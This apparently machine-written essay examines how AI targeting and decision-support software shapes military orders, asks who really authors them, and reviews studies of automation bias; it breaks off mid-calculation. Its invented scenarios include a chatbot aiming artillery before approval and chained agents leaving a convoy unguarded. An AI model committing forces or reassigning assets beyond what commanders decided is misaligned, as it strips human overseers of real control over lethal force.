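# Telling a Commander's Orders from an Algorithm's in Military Command and Control

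## What is a military order, and where does AI enter its making?

Military command and control is the way a commander directs armed forces. It combines the legal authority to give orders with the people, procedures and communications needed to carry them out and report back. Over the past decade, armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets, ranks the weapons that could strike them and helps compare plans. A person normally still approves the resulting order, but when software has supplied most of its content, it can be hard to tell whether the commander decided or merely passed on the software's answer.

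### Command, orders and recommendations

The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines command as the lawful authority that a commander holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. Control is the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes NATO's definition of command and control, which covers both and adds the implementation of orders.

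In this doctrine, command belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters. Command authority is therefore the legal power of a particular person to direct particular forces, held by appointment or delegation.

An order is a direction that a subordinate must obey because it comes from someone with command authority. The U.S. Army and NATO define an order more loosely, as any written, oral or signalled communication that conveys a superior's instructions to a subordinate (Vestner, 2021, *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*). An order's binding force comes from law. Managers and civilian leaders also give instructions, but the U.S. Army regards the legal power to enforce them as one of the things that set a military commander apart. An order must itself be lawful, but a lawful order is binding whether or not it is a good idea.

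A recommendation is a proposal from a staff officer or a system, and it binds nobody until a person with authority adopts it. An order may have the same wording. "Strike the bridge at dawn" is a recommendation on a planner's slide and becomes an order when a commander signs it. Even official doctrine is advisory in the American system, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". A report informs a superior of what has happened or what the enemy seems to be doing, without directing anyone to act.

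### Orders that other people wrote

Staff officers collect the information for an order, work out the plans and write most of the text. Headquarters have therefore never quite matched the traditional ideal, reproduced in *The Officer at Work* (Swain and Pierce, 2017), of the commander as the "controlling head" whose mind animates everyone below. The American *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) let the staffs of two units settle the details of an order directly with each other if their commanders allowed it. The order itself still had to pass from one commander to the other, and the commander could not shift his responsibility to his staff.

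Modern training keeps that division. In Marine Corps University's *7-41 Signature*, a short lesson for officers, the commander's approval is the last act in developing an order. The commander should review and sign the basic order but need not sign all the attached annexes, which hold much of the detail. The lesson also warns of the common problem of commanders signing an order before the staff has found and fixed its gaps and contradictions. Thus, well before any software took part, a signature was an imperfect sign of what the signer knew.

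Sometimes a subordinate signs for the commander. The U.S. Navy's *Required Signatures on Permanent Change of Station (PCS) Orders*, which governs orders moving personnel to a new post, allows this if the commanding officer has specifically delegated that power in writing. The subordinate must add the words "by direction of" and the commander's title. The Wisconsin National Guard's *Signature Blocks* (2025) also requires written delegation, with a copy to the chief or director of staff. According to the Semper Admin Portal's *Naval Correspondence Messages*, Marine Corps clerks check such signatures by pulling the delegation form from the file and verifying that its scope matches the subject of the letter.

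These rules cover administrative papers, not combat orders, but they show how armed forces tie a signature to authority. Someone who doubts a paper can trace it to a named commander, who remains responsible to the next level up even after delegating. The old arrangement also had an unwritten safeguard. The drafters were officers in the same headquarters, so a commander who wondered why the plan favoured the northern road could ask the person who had chosen it.

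### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented AI system in American headquarters is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, and its main builder is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains how it works. The system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. It shows this information on a single map with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations, and computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these detections and compares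 the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The same user can then order the strike and watch its effects.

Newer tools in Maven use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to answer questions in ordinary language, analyse uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every American combatant command was using Maven, and the United States relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

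The most quoted measure of its effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. This is strong evidence of saved labour, but it doesn't show how closely those 20 people examined what they approved.

### From intelligence picture to assessment

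Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) point out in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that issuing an order comes at the end of a longer process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual for headquarters staffs, gives the sequence for a planned operation. The headquarters receives a mission and analyses it, develops several courses of action, tests and compares them, obtains approval for one and then produces the order. It sends out warning orders along the way so that units can start to prepare. For a strike on a target that has just appeared, the headquarters may do the same work in minutes.

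An order begins with the intelligence picture. Headquarters once struggled to get information in time, and many now have far more than they can read. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. AI tools filter this information, flag objects and merge the output of different sensors. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, Russia's Svod system, now reportedly reaching its forces in Ukraine, appears to do this for commanders and forward units. A machine detection at this stage is a kind of report, not an order, though it influences what everyone looks at next.

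Software moves from reporting to recommending when it generates options. Trabucco and Larsen describe two Israeli systems that do this. Gospel combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions, and Lavender analyses patterns of behaviour to identify suspected combatants. Maven's ranking of strike assets is another example. For larger operations, Vestner describes a U.S. Army program that turns a rough sketch of goals, actions and their sequence into a detailed course of action and tests whether it is feasible. People still supply the broad idea, but the program fills in much of what units would do.

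The next step is to choose an option. Simulations and wargaming software can estimate the risks and likely outcomes of each one, although there are fewer well-documented examples of AI in service for this step than for targeting. A person still makes the formal choice, but *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders, as they grow more confident in such tools, will tend to follow the advice without further scrutiny, especially when time is short. This would blur the boundary between supporting a decision and automating it.

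Drafting turns the choice into a written order. A standard U.S. Army order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Under doctrine, commanders prepare their statement of intent personally and leave much of the rest to the staff. This fixed format would suit a language model well, but CSIS lists no order-drafting tool among Maven's functions, and there is no good public evidence of one in service elsewhere. The closest example is a 2023 Palantir demonstration of capabilities then still planned, in which an analyst asked an AI assistant for courses of action and then advanced parts of the plan from the same window.

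An order takes force on release, when a person with authority signs, speaks or sends it. In Maven this happens on the same platform that displayed the target and ranked the weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers took time, but each one also put the target in front of a person who might have questioned it.

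Subordinates then execute the order, and machines may do part of that work. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses machine learning to recognise targets, and Trabucco and Larsen cite reports that Ukrainian forces have used it in a fully autonomous mode. The last step is assessment. Maven users follow the effects of a strike through surveillance feeds, and what they see informs the next order.

### Decision support, agents and autonomous weapons

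A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information or makes proposals, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Maven, Gospel and Lavender are examples. Project Ploughshares describes such systems as influencing the human decision-maker without formally replacing them.

An AI agent can also work out the steps toward a goal, and it may set tasks for other programs or, in principle, for military units. Maven already includes a tool for AI assistants, and in an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an agent took in detections from drone sensors but only recommended next steps. If an agent instead told another program to fetch new imagery, that would not be an order in the legal sense, because software has no duty to obey. Vestner observes that AI systems simply exchange information and don't need orders. If the agent sent the same instruction to a drone crew,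 it would look exactly like an order to them, but whether it bound them would depend on whether a person with command authority backed it.

Autonomous weapons differ from both because the software applies force itself. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A 2012 Pentagon directive distinguished these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and from human-supervised ones, which an operator can halt. A decision-support system does not fire weapons, but people act on its output believing that they are carrying out a commander's order. The question of who authored the order is therefore more pressing than the absence of a weapon might suggest.

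### In the loop, on the loop and authorised in advance

A person is "in the loop" if the system waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system proceeds unless they step in. Simonetti and Tripodi expected automation to speed up observation, interpretation and action, but thought decisions would still require a human "on the loop" to apply judgment and experience. The two terms describe when a person can intervene, but not how much they know about the case or how long they have to think about it.

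A commander can also give permission beforehand, through a standing authorisation that lets a system or a subordinate act within stated limits without asking again. Armed forces relied on these long before AI. Under the *Staff Officers Field Manual*, a subordinate commander who could neither carry out his orders nor report that he couldn't was to follow his own judgment and his commander's policy, and report afterwards. Current American doctrine goes further and requires subordinates to use their initiative when orders no longer fit the situation, provided they stay within the commander's intent. The commander remains responsible for what they do.

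Rules of engagement, the directives that permit and limit the use of force, work in a similar way, and Vestner proposes using them for AI. They could confine a system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, set time limits, specify in advance which targets it may or may not engage, and require it to flag anything unexpected. An officer who understands the purpose of an operation may see that an action within the limits would defeat it, whereas a program may have only the limits to go by. Under a standing authorisation, the commander chooses the boundaries, but perhaps nobody chooses the particular action the system takes within them.

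The legal author of an order is usually easy to find. It is the commander who issued it, or the one whose written delegation covers the signature. It may be much harder to establish how much of the order that person decided. A commander might write the intent while a vision model finds the target, a ranking algorithm puts one aircraft at the top of the list and a language model suggests the course of action, and the order still goes out under a single name. Vestner warned in 2021 that soldiers who receive instructions through a screen may have no way of knowing whether a human or an AI system created them. The commander who signed may not know either, at least not for every line.

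## How does an algorithm's output become an order that is hard to attribute?

Software can determine much of an order before anyone signs it. It may omit information from the commander's screen, make one option the default, or produce proposals faster than people can review them. It may also write the order's text, act on permission the commander gave days earlier, or hand tasks to other software. Even if staff can trace a proposal at first, they may lose track of its origin when it moves into another system.

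### Filtering and ranking

A commander can choose only from what appears on the screen. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible, which targets have priority and which courses of action look feasible, even where the commander keeps formal authority.

Talbert (2026), a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist, names this problem in *The Triage Trap* and distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and trusts the one the software recommends too much. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets, so even one who distrusts the recommendation has nothing to compare it with.

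Talbert saw a small version of this in a training exercise. His team's AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a role-player from the opposing side, who put on a simple disguise, lowered their head and left by a side exit. The software moved that camera's feed down its list, below feeds with more confident matches. An analyst found the role-player only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that the person had left. Talbert offers this single anecdote only as an illustration, but it shows how a headquarters can ignore a side exit without anyone deciding to.

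When several options do appear, their ranking, as in Maven's list of assets for a strike, depends on a judgment about what counts most. Suppose an aircraft with a small bomb needs nine minutes to reach a target, and a rocket battery with a larger blast needs four. A formula that favours speed puts the rockets first, while one that favours a small blast puts the aircraft first. Whoever set the formula influences every later strike planned with it, without having seen any of the targets. The design of the screen can also influence the decision. Talbert points out that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, approval becomes the default.

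### Too many proposals to examine

Commanders approved targets in batches long before AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that the American air tasking cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets and produces a single document, the Air Tasking Order, that sets out a day's missions. But the cycle takes 72 hours, during which planners match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten the cycle, but they warn that such tools may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgment needs.

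A large number of proposals can leave approvers little time to review each one. In an example with invented numbers, three approvers on a 12-hour shift have 2,160 minutes between them. With no time set aside for meals, handovers or second opinions, they could spend an average of 5.4 minutes on each of 400 proposals, or 1.1 minutes on each of 2,000. If they spent ten minutes on each of 100 hard cases among the 2,000, they would have about 37 seconds for each of the other 1,900. They would also have to pick out those 100, and at that pace they would probably rely on the software to do it.

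According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, puts this at roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure assumes decisions were made one at a time, but several people can work at once, and planners may have approved some of the targets beforehand. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran much of Maven, as saying that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else for that hour, and one person handled each decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports concern about the speed of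 AI targeting from a hearing in Washington.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines an extreme case in which a ship's defences engage 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to signal her approval. She is in the loop throughout, but Simpson thinks it highly doubtful that she is responsible for the strikes in a way that would make her liable for mistakes, because she had no chance to make an informed decision about any of them.

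### Drafts, standing authorisations and agents

A person approving an order may check the target and the time but overlook the verb. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the right weapon for a building depends on whether the aim is to make it unusable for a while, make it unusable for good or destroy what is inside. If a language model changes a planner's "put out of action" to "destroy", it may change the weapon and the danger to people nearby. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that decision-support software could generate much of the Air Tasking Order, as well as fragmentary orders, which amend orders already in force. Maven already does a narrower task, automatically sending the target information and the fire order to the artillery once a person approves a strike.

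When software acts under a standing authorisation, the extent to which the commander decided on a particular action depends on what she foresaw. Suppose two commanders sign identical permissions to strike rocket launchers inside a certain zone, but only one has studied the villages there and considered what should happen if a launcher is parked beside a clinic. If the software then strikes a launcher beside a clinic, the paperwork won't show whether the commander had considered that situation.

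Some in the defence industry expect this arrangement to become normal. In a report described by Small Wars Journal, the AI company Scale accepts that people can no longer stay in the loop. People would instead set objectives and pre-authorised limits, and intervene when necessary. Scale sells AI to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in the forecast.

AI agents can add more steps between a commander's order and the instruction a unit receives. The Washington Times (2026) reports that two Scale executives foresee groups of agents that monitor the battlefield, make and test plans, and carry them out. For example, a commander might tell one agent to watch enemy launchers. That agent passes their locations to a second agent, which assigns drones to them, including one that was guarding a supply convoy. Each step is a reasonable interpretation of the one before, but nobody decided to leave the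 convoy unguarded, and the drone's crew sees only an instruction from headquarters.

Agents can also commit people to a course of action before anyone approves it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023) opens with an invented scene in which a chatbot alerts a commander to a suspicious truck. The chatbot has already advised an artillery unit to aim at the truck and stand by. The commander later sees a button marked "APPROVE FIRE ORDER". The unit has formally received only advice, but its guns are pointing at the truck, so refusing approval would mean stopping something already under way.

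### Losing the origin between systems

When staff moved targets between systems by hand, somebody knew where each one had come from. Direct links avoid copying errors and save time, which is why Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat them as a defining function of decision-support software. Maven can send fire orders directly to the system that controls Army artillery. According to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopedia article, it can also publish a target as a track on a military data link. If the link carries only the location, munition and time that a gun crew needs, the crew can't tell whether an analyst spent a day confirming the target or a program flagged it a minute ago with 60 per cent confidence.

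Weak evidence may come to look strong in the same way. Decision-support systems take in intelligence reports, briefings and orders as well as sensor data. Suppose one program flags a truck as a possible launcher, an officer mentions it in a report, and a second program treats the report as new evidence. Two independent sources now seem to support the identification, although both come from the same detection.

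People may also assume that another person or a system has already done the checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will double-check less if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". Talbert considers the remark that the AI has already checked something one of the most dangerous in an operations centre.

### Five tests of authorship

"Who decided?" can mean several things, and it helps to ask them separately:

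- Authority: who had the legal power to give the order?
- Content: who or what came up with the target, the method and the wording?
- Choice: who picked this course of action from among real alternatives?
- Understanding: who knew the reasons well enough to explain and defend them?
- Difference: would the order have been different without the machine?

The authority test usually has one clear answer. The other tests are matters of degree, and several people may each meet them in part. The content test identifies algorithmic orders, in which software determined the content of the direction, whether or not a person formally approved it. The difference test is the best guide to a de facto machine decision, in which a person gave approval but the system's output determined what was done.

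Public statements can conflate these questions. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that humans make the decisions and that "AI is not making lethal decisions." If he means that a person with authority approves each strike, that may well be true, but it does not answer the other four questions.

### One strike order and five answers

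The following example is invented, but its outline comes from one in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*. A colonel commands the artillery supporting a division that is about to cross a river. A week earlier, she signed a standing authorisation that lets the headquarters' software move surveillance drones within a set area. On the night before the crossing, an analyst asks the software to find rocket launchers that could hit the bridges. It combines radio intercepts, satellite images and social media posts, and finds 3,000 objects that might be launchers. It displays the 40 that score above a threshold engineers chose months earlier. The third item on the list is a launcher in a farm shed.

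An agent sends a drone to watch the shed. The analyst selects the launcher and asks for ways to strike it, and the software ranks an aircraft with a small bomb first. Then the drone's video suggests that the launcher is about to leave, so the analyst asks for options using only weapons already in range, which removes the aircraft from the list. A language model drafts an order for a rocket battery, whose munitions have a larger blast, and attaches a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The colonel has about a minute to read it. She sees that the estimate is within her limits and approves the order. The battery's screen shows a location, a munition, a time and her name.

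The order carries the colonel's authority because she approved it herself and commands the battery. But most of its content came from the software, which found the launcher, proposed the rockets and wrote the text. The analyst contributed the question, and the colonel added the limit on civilian harm.

The analyst made most of the choices. He picked one launcher from a list of 40 and ruled out the aircraft by asking only for weapons in range. The colonel saw one draft, which she could accept or refuse. She may not have known that an option with a smaller blast had topped the list a few minutes earlier. Nobody in the headquarters chose to leave out the 2,960 objects below the threshold.

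No one understood all the reasons. The colonel could explain why launchers near the crossing mattered, but not why this shed scored higher than another. The analyst had seen the images but did not know how the software weighed them against the radio intercepts. The engineers knew how the scoring worked but knew nothing about the river.

The difference test's answer depends on what one imagines removing. Without the software, the analyst probably wouldn't have found the shed that night, and there would have been no order. But if a scout had reported the same launcher, the colonel would probably have ordered a strike anyway, since her plan was to protect the crossing. If the colonel approves 398 of every 400 drafts, removing her would change the outcome for only two. That might mean that she approves without thinking, or that the drafts are good. Her approval rate alone doesn't show which is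 true, so experiments on how people respond to wrong recommendations are relevant.

These answers conflict only if we expect the order to have a single author. The battery's crew mainly needs to know about authority, because that determines whether they must obey. If it turns out that a family was in the shed, an investigator will care more about content and choice, since the mistake could lie in the threshold, the analyst's request or the civilian estimate. An army deciding whether to keep the software would want to know what difference it made.

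### Was there ever a clean line?

A sceptic could reply that no order ever had a single author. *AI Enabled Decisions*, an essay in E-International Relations (2022), argues that decisions are outputs of processes rather than single moments. If software joins the process, it changes the result even when a person keeps the final choice. Existing military practice supports this view. Before an operation, American staffs identify "decision points", moments at which they expect the commander to face a choice, and set out possible responses in a table, so they have done part of the deciding before the commander chooses.

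Bode (2025), a professor of international relations, uses the term "distributed agency" in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* for a capacity to decide and act that emerges from the interaction of people and machines. Practices range from those that leave more room for human judgment to those that give more weight to the machine. Distributed agency also involves many people and connected systems at once, so a study of one operator at one screen would miss much of it. Bode warns that a person placed at the end of such a process may be merely ornamental.

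The sceptic is right that staffs settled many details of orders long before software did, but that doesn't mean software merely replaces a staff officer. When a commander questioned a planner, he had a duty to answer. His answer might be mistaken or self-serving, but she could press him on it or ask a colleague who had studied the map separately. Such independent views are harder to find when many headquarters use the same software, because one badly chosen threshold can hide the same kind of target from all of them. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for smaller staffs that rely on AI agents, which could also leave commanders with fewer colleagues to ask.

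The question of authorship still matters when practices lie on a spectrum. Bode wants armed forces to map where their own practices lie on that spectrum and judge which are acceptable, and they would need to ask something like the five questions above to do so.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, still try to separate the software's role clearly from the human's. In their model of command, "the system performs; the human evaluates." Software could have more freedom in gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, while designating or engaging a target would require immediate human approval. Bode also suggests that machine influence may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. The triage trap complicates both views. In the river example, the software excluded 2,960 objects while doing what looked like data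 processing, and the colonel's evaluation began only afterwards. Dividing the work by task will protect her judgment only if somebody regularly checks what the software excluded.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

Others would accept that machines take part in decisions and put those machines formally under command. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates rather than tools. Nichols, who has served in the U.S. military as an enlisted airman and as an officer, tests his ideas on dozens of agents he runs in his basement, which try to buy underpriced computer hardware before scalpers do. He gives them an intent and limits, and they keep working when they can't reach him.

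Nichols bases his approach on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. He wants commanders to qualify agents on real tasks, as they would certify soldiers, because the agents' abilities are so uneven. In tests by the research organisation METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a 30-hour robotics task but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. He also wants units to control the models they use, since a vendor shares control of any agent that runs on its servers. Nichols concedes that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable for its actions when placed under command, so the commander must own every authority and every risk.

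Nichols finds some support in official policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". He reads "respect" as implying a choice between following a rule and breaking it, which only a subordinate has.

His proposal would help with two of the tests. Authority would be clear, and a commander who had studied her agents' record would know better what to expect from them. But a commander who accepts responsibility for the risk of an agent's decision still hasn't made that decision herself.

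The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than it first appears, because a captain acting on a colonel's intent gives orders under his own name and authority, while the colonel answers for having entrusted him with the task. Both are authors, at different levels. If an agent takes the captain's place, nobody holds authority at that level, so its orders must count as the colonel's, including those she never saw and might have forbidden. The more freedom she gives the agent, the more orders carry her authority without her having chosen them. Nichols limits this problem at home with guardrails, restricted tools and kill switches, and a mistake by his agents risks little more than a bad purchase. A commander could use the same controls, but each would reduce the independence that made the agents useful when cut off.

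### Advice that a commander cannot assess

Nichols's commander learns to trust her agents by studying what they do well, while Simpson considers what happens when software does better than she can judge. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the expert commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion, at first thought it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played it at one in 10,000. Later commentary identified it as the move that won the game.

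Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to have it too. Part of the software's value would come from plans that a good officer would reject. For example, it might recommend sending a tank into a town, where tanks are vulnerable and a commander would normally send soldiers on foot. The software may have calculated that few enemy infantry are nearby and that speed will decide who holds a bridge. But the commander may see only the recommendation, which looks reckless given everything she has learned.

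She can't judge such a plan by the usual principles, because it breaks them. If she follows her own judgment, she can defend herself in terms that other officers accept, but she may give up a decisive advantage. If she follows the software, she can rely only on its general record, which other people established when they tested and approved the system. Simpson concludes that responsibility shifts from the commander towards the institutions that authorise and regulate such systems. He extends this to unsurprising recommendations. If a military knows that the software's plans achieve its objectives better, with less risk to its own personnel and to civilians, he thinks commanders have a duty to comply.

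A commander under that duty would meet the test of authority but fail most of the other four. The software would supply the content of the order, she would have no real choice to make, and perhaps nobody in the headquarters would understand the reasons. The order could be entirely lawful even though it was the machine's in every other sense.

Simpson admits that training can't reproduce a real enemy, who adapts, so an algorithm's good record in training may mislead a commander when she most needs it. His evidence comes from games and from a simulated dogfight that an AI pilot won 5–0. Go has fixed rules, and everyone agrees on who has won. AlphaGo's designers set it to maximise its chance of winning and to ignore the margin of victory. Simpson says that the choice of what to optimise hardly matters in Go but is likely to matter a great deal in real life.

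That choice leaves the commander something to decide even when she can't follow the plan. The War on the Rocks article on the Iran war describes a lawful strike on an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire. Under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. Software might find an excellent way to kill the man when it would be better to let him keep talking. A commander who knows what the software maximises can notice this and refuse. If she doesn't know, she has lost control of the order's purpose as well as its method.

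## When people approve machine recommendations, are they deciding?

A commander can refuse a recommendation only if she is willing to disagree with the software. Researchers study this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Depending on the task, people may keep their own answer nearly every time or give it up most of the time.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

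*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on future officers. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

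The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to it. These rates include cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the rate among people who started with the correct answer must have been somewhat higher.

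The study also looked for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. It reports this error in about 45% of AI rounds in both groups, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the AI was right in about half of those rounds, so a 45% rate means that participants kept their answers after roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them had probably given the right answer already, which may explain the high rate. Distrust can still do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the study describes as the combat system's correct identification.

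The aircraft task comes from an earlier and much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, and participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds that included advice. Willingness to switch rose and then fell with background in AI, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background had a 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that complete novices distrust AI, while people who know a little about it overestimate both the technology and their own understanding. Much of the advice was right, so these figures don't show how often people were wrong to switch. The West Point study came closer to measuring that.

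### When people have no way to check

People deferred far more in a simulated drone mission. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people eight images in quick succession, each carrying a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it warned participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

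When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance, after the robot disagreed. Those who reversed had initially been less confident, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Reversing didn't make them more confident. They seem to have deferred without being convinced, and those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more.

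The two experiments differ in several ways, including the participants and the robot's human-like face and gestures. The most important difference may be that people in the easier aircraft rounds could check the wings and tail against a guide, while those in the drone task had only a fading memory to rely on. A colonel who sees a location, a confidence score and a summary written by the software is more like the people in the drone task, even if she has years of experience.

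### Advice from a familiar assistant

Officers will often work with the same system for months. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a talking robot as their assistant and 21 with a person. At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving every civilian would mean about 6 million deaths, and saving every soldier about 4 million.

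The cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When it recommended the opposite priority, minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original choice. Some might have changed their minds merely because the researchers kept asking, and the study had no group that answered three times without advice to test this. Still, many of these cadets would have signed a different order depending on which recommendation they had read last.

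Of the cadets, 49% changed their first choice after the robot's advice and 48% did so after the human assistant's. At West Point, too, cadets switched about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. This supports the sceptic's point that commanders deferred to their staffs long before software arrived, though a mistake in a shared program can spread more widely.

### Language models

There is less experimental evidence on officers who use language models, so the best available studies are of ordinary users. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes two. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that users spent less and less time checking a model's answers, and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. They call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default manner made people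 more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

Language models also make deference harder to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this to their conversational style, long and complex answers, and wide range of uses. Unlike an aircraft label, an intelligence summary can be mostly right and still contain an important error. In a staff exercise described by Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages averaged 20 once a model wrote them. The staff also gave the model its own earlier summaries for reference, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's objectives five days ahead. The longer summaries may well have been more useful, but a commander with ten minutes to read can check a much smaller part of them.

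### What officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems whose features he varied. The officers expressed more trust in systems that were precise, served non-lethal purposes, left some control to people and came under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members simply defer to machines. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who believes in human control may still approve a doubtful target when tired.

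Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, they cite earlier research for the claim that people in high-stakes settings accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. The West Point result is far below that range, so the figure can't be a general rule. They worry more that officers who rely on AI throughout their careers will never develop the judgement needed to overrule it, which experiments lasting minutes or even months can't settle.

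### Measuring the human share of a decision

Counting disagreements gives a rough idea of whether a person is making any difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a more exact measure. They call it causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to what happens, as distinct from the duties the person formally holds. For a system that recommends and a person who makes the final choice, the formula is:

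Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action taken and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the action before learning the machine's output, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score ranges from 0, when the machine's output completely determines the action, to 1, when it reveals nothing about the action.

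Suppose software recommends "strike" in half of all cases and "hold" in the other half, and an officer departs from its advice at random 5% of the time. Her actions still divide evenly between the two options, so H(Z) is one bit. Once an observer knows the recommendation, the only remaining uncertainty is whether this is one of the cases in which she departs from it:

H(Z | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29 bits

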